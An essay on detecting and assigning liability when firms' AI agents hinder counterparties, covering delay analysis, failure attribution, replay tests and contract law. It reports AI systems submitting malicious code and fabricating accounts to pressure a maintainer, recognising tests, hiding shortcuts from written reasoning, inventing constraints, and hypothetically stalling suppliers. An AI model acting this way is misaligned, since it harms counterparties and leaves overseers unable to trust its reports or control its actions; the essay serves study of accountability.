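Detecting hindrance requires records. The construction industry has long experience of disputes over delays, and the Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017) gives detailed advice on record-keeping. It says the parties should agree before signing on which records to keep, who produces and checks them, and who can see them. They should make the records while the work is going on. Progress records should contain only facts, and representatives of both sides should sign them where practicable.

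The most useful log for an AI agent is a provenance record of what the agent was told, what it had authority to do and what it did. Chugh and colleagues want each agent to sign a tamper-evident record of every conversation, so that nobody can later deny having sent a message. Reid and colleagues explain that a signature commits a firm to its account of an action but does not prove that the action happened. The buyer's agent could sign an entry for "gate opened, day 42" while the gate stayed shut, so an investigator would also want the entry system's own log.

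If the supplier's log contains a request and no reply, the message may never have arrived, it may have arrived but never reached the agent's view, or the agent may have read and ignored it. The second case occurred often in the experiments on shared orders and bookings. A log that records delivery, reading and reply separately can distinguish the three. Someone must also be able to match entries across the two firms' logs, for example by showing that "access notice 12" in the supplier's log and "ticket 4417 from vendor agent 3" in the buyer's are the same message. Reid and colleagues therefore want a shared identity system as well as signed logs.

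Once the logs are joined, software can compare the events with the agreed process and list the departures. The supplier asked on day 40, and the buyer made no offer by day 42. The investigator then has to find out whether this departure caused the late test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the surrounding system before blaming an agent, which here would mean checking for a mail outage or a broken booking calendar.

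The investigator should ask the buyer's side for a justification only after establishing the order of events, and can then test the answer against that order. If the buyer's agent replies that a safety inspection closed the plant from day 42 to day 46, the inspection should have left its own records.

### Dividing the lost days

The Protocol is not legally binding unless the parties adopt it, which they rarely do, but tribunals have used it as a benchmark, more so in Australia than in the UK, according to Fenwick Elliott's *The SCL Delay and Disruption Protocol*. Its method is easy to apply to a smaller job than the packing machine. For example, a supplier has to fit a part at the buyer's plant, and the parties plan a test for day 10. The part arrives on day 12, the buyer's agent grants access on day 16, and the test takes place that day, six days late.

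| Period | Part | Access | Who caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 to day 12 | Not there | None | Both sides |
| Day 12 to day 16 | Ready | None | The buyer alone |

The buyer alone caused four days of the delay. The other two days are concurrent, meaning that either side's delay would have held up the test by itself. The Society of Construction Law says that a supplier's own concurrent delay should not shorten its extension, so this supplier gets all six days and owes no charge for lateness. The Society also limits the supplier's recovery to costs that it can separate from those of its own delay. If an idle installer costs $800 a day, the buyer owes $3,200 for four days. The supplier bears the other $1,600, because the installer would have spent those two days waiting for the part anyway.

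Lawyers disagree about what counts as concurrent. In the Society's example of true concurrent delay, which is close to this one, the owner fails to give access to the site while the contractor has nobody ready to work. CMS's *Law and regulation of concurrent delay in England* cites a 2018 Court of Appeal decision that instead requires causes "of approximately equal causative potency". When delays start at different times and overlap, the Society also recommends counting only the one that determines the finishing date. On that reasoning, all six days in the example could be attributed to the buyer, because the lack of access alone would have delayed the test until day 16.

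The choice makes little difference here, because the supplier gets a six-day extension either way. But suppose access had come on day 12 and the part on day 16. If the first two days were concurrent, the supplier would get a two-day extension, and at $1,000 a day it would owe $4,000 for lateness. If only the longer delay counted, it would get no extension and owe $6,000. Firms that want software to do this calculation should state in the contract which rule applies.

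Spare time in a schedule can make it harder to tell what caused a delay. On day 40 of the machine order, the supplier can wait until day 46 for access and still make the test. Construction planners call these six days float. If the buyer's agent grants access on day 45, it has broken a two-day reply rule but hasn't made the test late, and the Society would by default give no extension. But suppose the agent grants access on day 46 and the installer then loses a day to illness. The supplier misses the day-58 slot, and an analysis that starts from the missed slot will probably blame the illness. The Society warns that a buyer that uses up the float can leave the supplier paying for a later slip that would otherwise have been harmless. An agent could exploit this without ever causing a delay that would earn the supplier an extension. The record should therefore show who used the float, and the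 contract should specify who was entitled to it.

The Society discourages waiting until the end of a job to assess delays. During the job, an assessor can estimate how a known event, such as a late reply, will affect the schedule. Afterwards, it is generally more reliable to start from the delay and consider everything that might have caused it. After every missed step, agents could estimate its effect on the schedule with little effort, while both sides can still correct the record.

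Some hindrance makes work more expensive without making it late. In construction this is called disruption, and it needs a different analysis. The Society prefers the measured mile, which compares productivity on disrupted work with productivity on similar work that went normally. Suppose the installer connects ten sensors a day, then only six a day once the buyer's agent starts requiring a new pass every morning. The last 60 sensors take ten days of labour instead of six. The supplier can claim for the extra four days if the contract or the law allows it.

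### Tracing a failure to an agent

Delay analysis works well when each step clearly belongs to one side. It is harder when a mistake passes through several agents before anyone notices. Suppose one of the buyer's agents misreads "twelve days" as "two days", another offers a two-day window, and the supplier's agent rejects it. The misreading caused the delay, even though the rejection came last.

Researchers call the search for that earlier step "failure attribution". In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Its labels identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The same year, Cemri and colleagues introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in such teams that covers design, coordination and verification.

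Later methods have improved on the original ones, but they still make many mistakes. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the simplest Who&When method, in which a model judges the whole log at once, with three recent models. This method named the right agent about 62% of the time and the exact step 15% to 18% of the time. The paper's new method works out which steps used information from which earlier steps, then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. With the best of the three models, it named the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

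In one of these runs, at step 12, an agent retrieved a table of the highest-grossing films. At step 16, a second agent compared two rankings and left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. At step 19, the team answered that the rankings shared five films instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the step where the error occurred.

Scores are higher on Who&When Pro, a newer dataset. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the dataset's makers produced 12,326 failed runs by inserting one mistake into a successful run and keeping the runs that then failed. On a sample of text runs, Deng and colleagues identified the right agent in 85.4% of cases, the right step in 80.3%, and the right kind of error in only 41%.

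Those scores may overstate how well the methods work, because inserted mistakes can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a simple classifier that read one step at a time, so it could not follow how a mistake spread. In the two agent systems whose logs included reasoning, it still picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. A buyer's agent that misreads a message in an ordinary way would not leave such an obvious sign.

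Many natural failures have no single decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In another dataset, 81.1% of logs contained more than one error. Such failures, like the delay between day 10 and day 12, may not be attributable to one party.

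Naming the right side matters most in a dispute between two firms, but a method can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. An arbitrator who blamed the buyer's slow reply, when the real cause was the buyer's cancellation of a test slot, would choose the right firm but probably get the number of days wrong. Guessing between two firms would be right half the time, so 72% is less impressive than it sounds. These methods also start with a complete log of the run, while each firm in a dispute starts with only its own part.

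*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that software propose an attribution, that a person sign it, and that the record keep the proposal and the signature distinct. That seems right for any attribution one firm will use against another.

### Comparing counterparties

None of this shows whether the buyer's agent singled the supplier out. One way to find out is to compare how quickly the agent answers different suppliers.

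Suppose the food company's agent received 20 requests for site access in one month. Five came from the machine supplier, and those five got the five slowest replies. There are 15,504 ways to choose five requests out of 20, so if the agent treated all the suppliers alike, the chance of this result would be 1 in 15,504.

That assumes the requests were alike. Twelve days of installation takes longer to arrange than a morning delivery, and a request that arrives on a Friday evening may wait for a manager. The machine supplier might also use a message format that the agent tends to misfile. The timing of a slowdown can help separate these explanations. If replies to the machine supplier slowed just after the rival machine came onto the market, and replies to everyone else did not, a format that the agent had always tended to misfile would not explain the change.

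The test misses an agent that stalls all its counterparties equally. It can also mislead an auditor looking for a victim, because among 100 suppliers one always waits longest. Starting with a reason for suspicion, such as the rival machine, and then checking the supplier involved is safer.

### Replaying the decision

A more direct test is to put the agent back in the same situation, change one fact and see whether it acts differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this in October 2026 after an incident in its own testing. In July, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

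*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the model attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulated character. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools in place of the internet.

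Even with 16 such additions, the model went on with the attack in every run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Yet when asked directly, it usually acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person, even with far fewer additions. Several other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their conduct. An auditor who only asks the buyer's agent whether it would stall a supplier will therefore learn little.

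An auditor could use AISI's method on the machine order, although AISI was not studying trade. They would restore the buyer's agent to its day-40 state and run it 50 times with the rival's offer in its records and 50 times without. Suppose the agent leaves the access request unanswered in 30 runs with the offer and 6 without. If the offer never makes the agent more likely to answer, then it caused about 24 of the 30 failures to answer, or 80%. The auditor could also keep the offer and change the supplier's name or the label on the supplier's software, since at least one model has helped other agents more when they carried its own label.

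The 80% estimate applies to the actual silence on day 40 only if the replay is faithful. The auditor needs the same version of the model, its instructions and its saved summary, so firms should keep all three. The simulated plant also has to be convincing, because a buyer's agent that recognised a replay might open the gate. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it was too aware of the simulation. In a broader set of 100 simulated exercises, the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected a test more often, so the researchers could not tell how much the models had improved.

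### Why most flags would be wrong

Replays take effort, so a marketplace would probably use a cheap automatic detector to choose which cases to replay. Suppose one firm's agent needs something from another firm's agent in 10,000 handoffs, and 1% of these involve obstruction. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of the obstructed handoffs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
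|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct. The detector performs well on both honest and obstructed handoffs, but most flags are wrong because honest handoffs outnumber obstructed ones 99 to 1.

Catching more obstruction would barely make the detector's flags more reliable. Even if it found all 100 cases, only 17% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the original detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would make about 65% of its flags correct. If agents obstructed 10% of handoffs, two-thirds of the original detector's flags would be correct, but nobody knows the true rate of obstruction.

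A second test of the flagged cases, with the same error rates, would leave 81 correct flags and about 25 false ones, so 77% of the flags would be correct. These figures hold only if the two tests' errors are independent. They may not be, since both tests could wrongly flag a message lost in transit as obstruction.

Given these numbers, a flag can justify a reminder or a call to the plant manager, since either does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but it can't justify suspending an agent from the marketplace. An agent that retaliated against every flagged counterparty would harm 495 honest ones, and the programming agents in Anthropic's experiment were quick to assume sabotage. Extending the supplier's deadline requires only the delay analysis, not a finding about motive.

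### Plausible excuses

An agent can also delay while following the agreed process. In the meeting experiments, for example, a detector that measured only response times would have missed the stalling agent.

Excuses are easier to check when they are specific. An investigator can compare "the plant is closed on Tuesday" with the entry system's log, but "operational reasons" leaves little to check. The parties could therefore require a specific reason whenever an agent refuses or postpones a step. In case (b), where the buyer's agent keeps requesting revisions, the investigator can check each objection against the drawings. If the fourth objection concerns a bracket that has not changed since the first drawing, the agent could have raised it in round one.

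Järviniemi and colleagues found a pattern in the bad justifications that Mythos 5 and other models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All the clearly invalid justifications they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have let the model carry on. In one of the 15 kinds they listed, a model concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants. A human who uses such assistants would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way.

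An investigator can look for the same pattern in a buyer's agent. If honest mistakes favoured each side equally often, ten in a row that favoured the buyer would have about a one in a thousand chance. (The buyer might reply that the ten came from a single misunderstanding, and the investigator would have to check.)

Sometimes a person supplies the false excuse. Chugh and colleagues found that models refused direct requests to lie but passed on false information that their principals presented as fact. If a manager at the food company tells its agent that the plant is closed, the agent can repeat this in good faith. Its outgoing messages will not show where the claim came from, so a provenance record has to include what the agent was told and by whom.

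Training agents to avoid suspicious patterns could backfire. In their discussion of agents that collude on prices, Reid and colleagues warn that optimising an agent against a monitor encourages it to find other channels. An agent that learned not to reply late might become fussier about drawings instead.

### Confidential logs and scattered evidence

The comparison and replay tests both need the buyer's data. The buyer's logs may contain other suppliers' prices, the plant's schedule and the most the buyer was willing to pay. A supplier could allege obstruction just to see this information. The Society of Construction Law wants the two sides to share most project records, but says competition law and business confidentiality may justify withholding some cost records.

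AISI and Anthropic dealt with a similar problem in the Mythos 5 investigation. They agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts while a larger group saw redacted versions, and they arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. Two firms could likewise let a neutral examiner read both logs and report only the relevant dates. They would need to agree on this before the work starts, since a buyer whose agent is under suspicion on day 47 has little reason to volunteer its log.

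Firms could also disclose only part of a log without asking the other side to trust them completely. Each day the buyer would send the supplier a hash of every numbered log entry. In a dispute, the buyer would reveal the entries about site access, and the supplier could check them against the hashes. The supplier could tell from the numbering how many entries the buyer had withheld, but not whether any of them were relevant, so the examiner might still have to look at the rest.

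Some evidence is spread across so many parties that no two logs together contain all of it. In one of Chugh and colleagues' experiments, an adversary sought a professor's weekly calendar by having several students' agents each ask when the professor was free on a single weekday, then combining the answers. Each request looked ordinary to the professor's agent, which disclosed the professor's availability and named calendar events in every run.

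Hindrance can be spread across counterparties in the same way. Suppose comparable buyers' agents answer 10% of requests late, while the food company's agent answers two out of five requests late for each of twelve suppliers. At the 10% rate, a supplier would get two or more late replies out of five about 8% of the time by chance, so no single supplier has strong evidence of hindrance. Together, the suppliers have 24 late replies out of 60, when six would be expected. If late replies are independent, the chance of at least 24 at that rate is about one in a billion.

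Reid and colleagues propose shared monitoring for problems that no single firm can see. To detect late replies, a marketplace would need only the times of requests and answers, not the messages. But even when the number of late replies is very unlikely to be due to chance, the cause can be innocent. Many firms' agents run on the same few models, and one faulty update could slow them all in the same week.

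## Whose reasons count and who answers for a breach

Whether the food company has broken its contract often doesn't depend on why its agent ignored the supplier. If the contract required access by day 42 and the gate stayed shut, the company is in breach whether its agent was stalling, lost the message or was switched off. Under contract law, a party is usually liable for failing to do what it promised, even if it tried hard.

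Reasons matter in less clear-cut cases. New York's prevention rule covers only intentional prevention, which could decide case (d), where the agent buys the last controllers. In case (b), a court that forbids arbitrary refusals would ask whether the buyer's agent objected to the drawings because of a defect or because of the cheaper rival machine. The Canadian duty of honesty forbids a party to knowingly mislead the other side. American courts also consider a party's good faith when deciding whether its breach is serious enough to let the other side stop performing.

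### Two kinds of record

In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, the law professor David Hoffman distinguishes two things that people call an agent's log. The first is the provenance record, which covers what the agent did but not why. Hoffman thinks the companies building this technology have nearly worked out how to secure that record. The second is what he calls a fidelity record, which would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted. He doubts one exists for most of today's models.

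Questioning the agent afterwards does not reliably establish why it acted. A purchasing manager who testifies about day 40 is either remembering or lying, but an agent composes a new answer when someone asks and may give a different one tomorrow. If the buyer's agent says in month six that it was waiting for the safety team, it may have constructed that plausible explanation from the same log the supplier's lawyer is reading.

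The provenance record may be enough to prove the motive if a person made the decision. If a manager wrote "let the deadline pass" in the agent's instructions, nobody needs the agent's reasoning to prove what the food company wanted. The motive is harder to prove if the manager wrote only "keep costs down" and the agent stopped replying after it saw the rival's price.

### Inferring intent from conduct

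*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can manage without an AI agent's own account, because they have never observed intent directly. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke, but the court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. The paper concludes that intent is a tool for allocating responsibility, and that a court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

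*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Jones Walker, summarises a proposal for five factors. A court would consider how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles, whether its designers meant it to win people's trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where its deployer used it. No court has to apply these factors yet.

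Gervais and Nay also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a server despite missing components, permission errors and other faults in the test environment. In 50 trials it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. In the second, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that their instructions did not contain.

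These results suggest that an agent can pursue a goal steadily enough for a court to call its conduct purposeful, but they are less useful for identifying the goal. Four rounds of revisions are consistent with either stalling or trying to get the drawings right, and an agent that leaves a message unanswered shows no persistence at all. Courts also infer purpose from conduct based on experience with people, who are less likely than agents to forget their own earlier requests. A court would therefore need other evidence, such as a replay or a comparison with how the agent treated other suppliers.

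Hoffman agrees that courts mostly, but not always, look at outward conduct. Even in *Lucy*, the buyer had to believe that the sale was real. When a contract is ambiguous, courts sometimes look at past dealings to work out what the parties understood by it. Hoffman worries that two agents closing one deal overnight will have no such history. This is less of a problem in a long-running transaction. By day 40 of the machine order, the two sides may have exchanged dozens of messages that show how each understood the buyer's right of approval.

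### What written reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text looks like the fidelity record that Hoffman doubts exists, so researchers have tested whether it reflects what led to the model's answer. They often plant a hint in the question, find the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Hoffman cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about a quarter of the time.

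Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 newer open-weight models. They asked the models for a position on questions such as whether a county board should resettle refugees, and gave them information about the user's views. This information was either in the user's message or in the same text returned by a tool, as if the model had looked it up. They then took the answers that matched the user's views and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

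Every model recorded this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's views from material such as raw emails than when they read them in a summary.

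This is discouraging for the machine order, because the buyer's agent would probably learn of the $85,000 rival from an email or a market search. But Gema and colleagues studied opinions, and the gap could be larger or smaller for purchases.

Other work supports the same conclusion. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, the reasoning behind them was almost as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers, except in GPT-4o. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model gave the answer suggested by a planted cue 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue, yet most of the steps it wrote had little effect on the answer. More encouragingly, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than other models, although that finding rests on one type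 of hint.

Training can also lead agents to leave their reasons out of their written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (results quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. A developer that penalised agents for writing about delaying a counterparty could likewise produce agents that delay without writing about it.

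An agent's written reasoning is still some evidence of its motive. Suppose an arbitrator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival's price caused the silence on day 40. Suppose also that the price would appear as a reason in what the agent wrote 25% of the time if it was the cause, and 1% of the time if it was not. Finding the price there would raise the probability from 50% to 96%, which could help the supplier a great deal. Not finding it would lower the probability only to 43%, which should hardly help the buyer.

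### Excluding agents' reasoning by contract

Hoffman suggests that firms might agree to keep their agents' prompts, logs and reasoning out of disputes, and drafts a clause to do it. Under the clause, this material is not part of the contract. Neither side can bring a claim based on an account of why an agent "reached, proposed, or accepted any term", or demand the records of the other side's agent to change, supplement or interpret the terms. The exceptions include fraud, disputes about an agent's authority, and attempts to prove that a party deliberately made its agent conceal a record.

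The clause concerns how the parties formed the contract and what it means, so it would not affect most disputes about performance. For example, it would not stop a supplier from using the day-40 log to prove that the buyer's agent read its request and ignored it, because the supplier would not be using the log to reinterpret the contract.

But agents also propose and accept terms during performance. In case (e), the two sides are negotiating a change to the specification, so the clause could exclude the agent's reasons for demanding $8,000. Case (b) is arguable, because the approved drawings may become part of the contract. The clause might also stop the supplier from using the buyer's logs of earlier orders to show that the buyer always gave access the same day, since the supplier would be trying to add to the terms.

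Firms could extend the clause to performance. This would spare them expensive arguments over unreliable evidence, and disputes about access can usually be decided from the dates alone. But it would also protect a firm whose agent had written down why it was stalling. A narrower clause seems better if it excludes explanations an agent produces after the dispute begins but still admits records it made at the time. Canadian firms could not use either version to escape the duty of honest performance.

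### Who answers for the agent

Software cannot pay damages, so somebody else has to answer for what an agent does. In the United States, the starting point is section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* reports that 49 states have adopted the Act. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. According to the official comment, the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Hoffman reads this as a rule that attributes the agent's acts to its deployer.

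Section 14 would apply fairly directly if the buyer's agent agreed to a new test date, but less directly if the agent never answered a message. Gervais and Nay extend the same logic to performance, treating AI as an instrument through which a party carries out its duties or fails to. The supplier hardly needs this extension for most breaches. If the food company owed access and did not provide it, it is liable, just as it would be if it had left the job to a subcontractor who forgot.

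Attribution matters more when a claim depends on something the agent told the other side. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket. The airline denied liability, arguing that the chatbot was legally distinct and responsible for itself. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. By the same reasoning, the food company would have to answer for the false statement if its agent told the supplier that the plant was closed when it wasn't.

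California has since restricted this kind of defence by statute. Lee and colleagues explain that a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much of the fault was its own. Hoffman gives a practical reason for such rules, which is that firms would deploy their agents more aggressively if they could blame them.

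Under a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which Gilbert + Tobin also describe, a deployer need not honour an agent's action if it could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known this. If the food company's agent suddenly offered $10 million for the packing machine, the supplier could not hold the company to it. This exception should not excuse silence about site access, because the company's duty to open the gate does not come from anything its agent did.

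When a claim depends on knowledge, a court also has to decide whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this question for older software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). A fault had cut off Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange from outside market prices. A program belonging to B2C2, a trader, fell back on a preset price, other traders' programs accepted it, and B2C2 gained bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake, but the court found it liable for the reversal.

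The programs were deterministic and did exactly what their programmers had written, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the test was whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The relevant period ran from when the programmer wrote the software until the programs made the trade.

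This test works badly for current agents. Probably nobody programmed the food company's agent to ignore access requests whenever a cheaper machine comes onto the market. If only a programmer's knowledge counted, the supplier could never show that the company intentionally prevented performance.

A court could adapt the test by considering what people at the company knew at any time up to the breach. If the supplier phoned the plant manager on day 42 and the gate still stayed shut, the manager would have made a choice. The supplier therefore has good reason to contact a person early, even if the contract does not require it.

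A court could also combine what the company's agents knew. Gervais and Nay point out that courts already combine employees' knowledge when they decide whether a corporation has committed a crime. In case (d), one agent might know that it was buying the last controllers and another that the supplier needed one. Together they would know what the buyer in *Patterson* knew when she outbid her seller. This rule would be harsh on a company whose systems are badly connected, but without it, a company could avoid responsibility by keeping its agents ignorant of each other's work.

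Neither *Quoine* nor *Moffatt* decided whether an AI agent had hindered a counterparty's performance. Hoffman, writing in May 2026, expected disputes over firms' agents to arise soon, and the review by Lee and colleagues in July mentions no ruling on hindrance. There may be a ruling that neither source covers, but for now the law on this point has to be inferred from cases about people and simpler software.

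### The developer's influence

The phrase "programming and use" can describe two different companies, because the food company uses the agent but a developer trained it. Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers have persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for their users. She calls developers "shadow principals" and thinks agency law should adapt its existing tools to address them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the same term for platforms and advertisers as well.

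Suppose the developer trained the agent to treat a counterparty's urgency as a negotiating tactic, and the agent therefore ignored the access request. That reason would not appear in the food company's instructions. Or suppose the developer has a deal with the seller of the rival machine, like the shopping agent's company in Riedl and Desai's example. The agent might then delay the supplier in a way that serves neither party to the contract.

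The food company should still answer to the supplier in both cases, because it chose the agent, while the supplier had no say in that choice and cannot inspect the training. Whether the company can recover its loss from the developer will depend largely on their contract. Hoffman notes that AI providers' terms already disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of their systems' output. A company that plans to let an agent run a large order should therefore negotiate with the developer over who is responsible for hindrance before it deploys the agent.

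### The installer at the gate

A breach may involve more companies than the two that signed the contract. Hoffman describes a "liability cascade" in which one failed transaction leads to claims among the buyer, the supplier, the purchasing platform, the companies that provide the model and its tools, and the payment processor. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single logical end.

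The installer in the machine order has a contract with the supplier, but the buyer's agent controls the gate. If the agent keeps the installer waiting for five days at $800 a day, the installer loses $4,000. The buyer normally owes the installer nothing under the machine contract, since contracts usually bind only the people who make them.

The installer can claim from the supplier, which can then claim from the buyer. Each firm relies on a contract it has signed, and nobody has to prove why the agent kept the gate shut. But each contract can reduce the claim. If the installer's contract pays only $500 a day for waiting, the installer gets $2,500 and bears the other $1,500 itself. If the installer's contract pays nothing for delays that the buyer causes, the supplier may have no waiting cost to pass on. The supplier might also drop its claim to win the buyer's next order, or become insolvent.

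**Suing the buyer directly.** Many legal systems allow a claim against someone who wrongfully interferes with another person's contract. The American *Restatement (Second) of Torts* covers intentional and improper conduct that prevents a person from performing a contract with someone else or makes that performance more expensive. This is very close to hindrance, although not every state accepts the rule. English law is narrower and generally requires the defendant to have induced a breach or used unlawful means.

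The installer would have difficulty proving intent. Gervais and Nay explain that in American tort law, people can intend a harm without wanting it if they know that it is substantially certain to follow. An agent might meet that standard if it had read both the access request and the installation schedule and a court attributed its knowledge to the food company, but not if it had lost the message. The installer could argue instead that the company had supervised its agent negligently, a type of claim that *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes. But courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The installer would therefore have to prove more about the agent's reasons than the supplier would, probably with less access to the agent's logs.

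The buyer, supplier and installer could all sign a short agreement about site access. The buyer would be the debtor and the installer the creditor in the notation for commitments, so the installer could claim $800 for each day of delay by proving only the dates. The machine contract could instead give the installer a right to enforce the access term, which many legal systems allow.

The buyer would take on an obligation to a firm it did not choose, and could pay twice for the same loss. If the installer claimed its full $4,000 directly and the supplier also claimed the $2,500 it had paid the installer, the buyer would owe $6,500 for a $4,000 loss. The agreement should therefore specify who can claim for waiting time. Negotiating these terms would cost more than it saved for a one-morning repair, but it is probably worth adding a page to the agreement for a twelve-day installation that can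 start no later than day 46.
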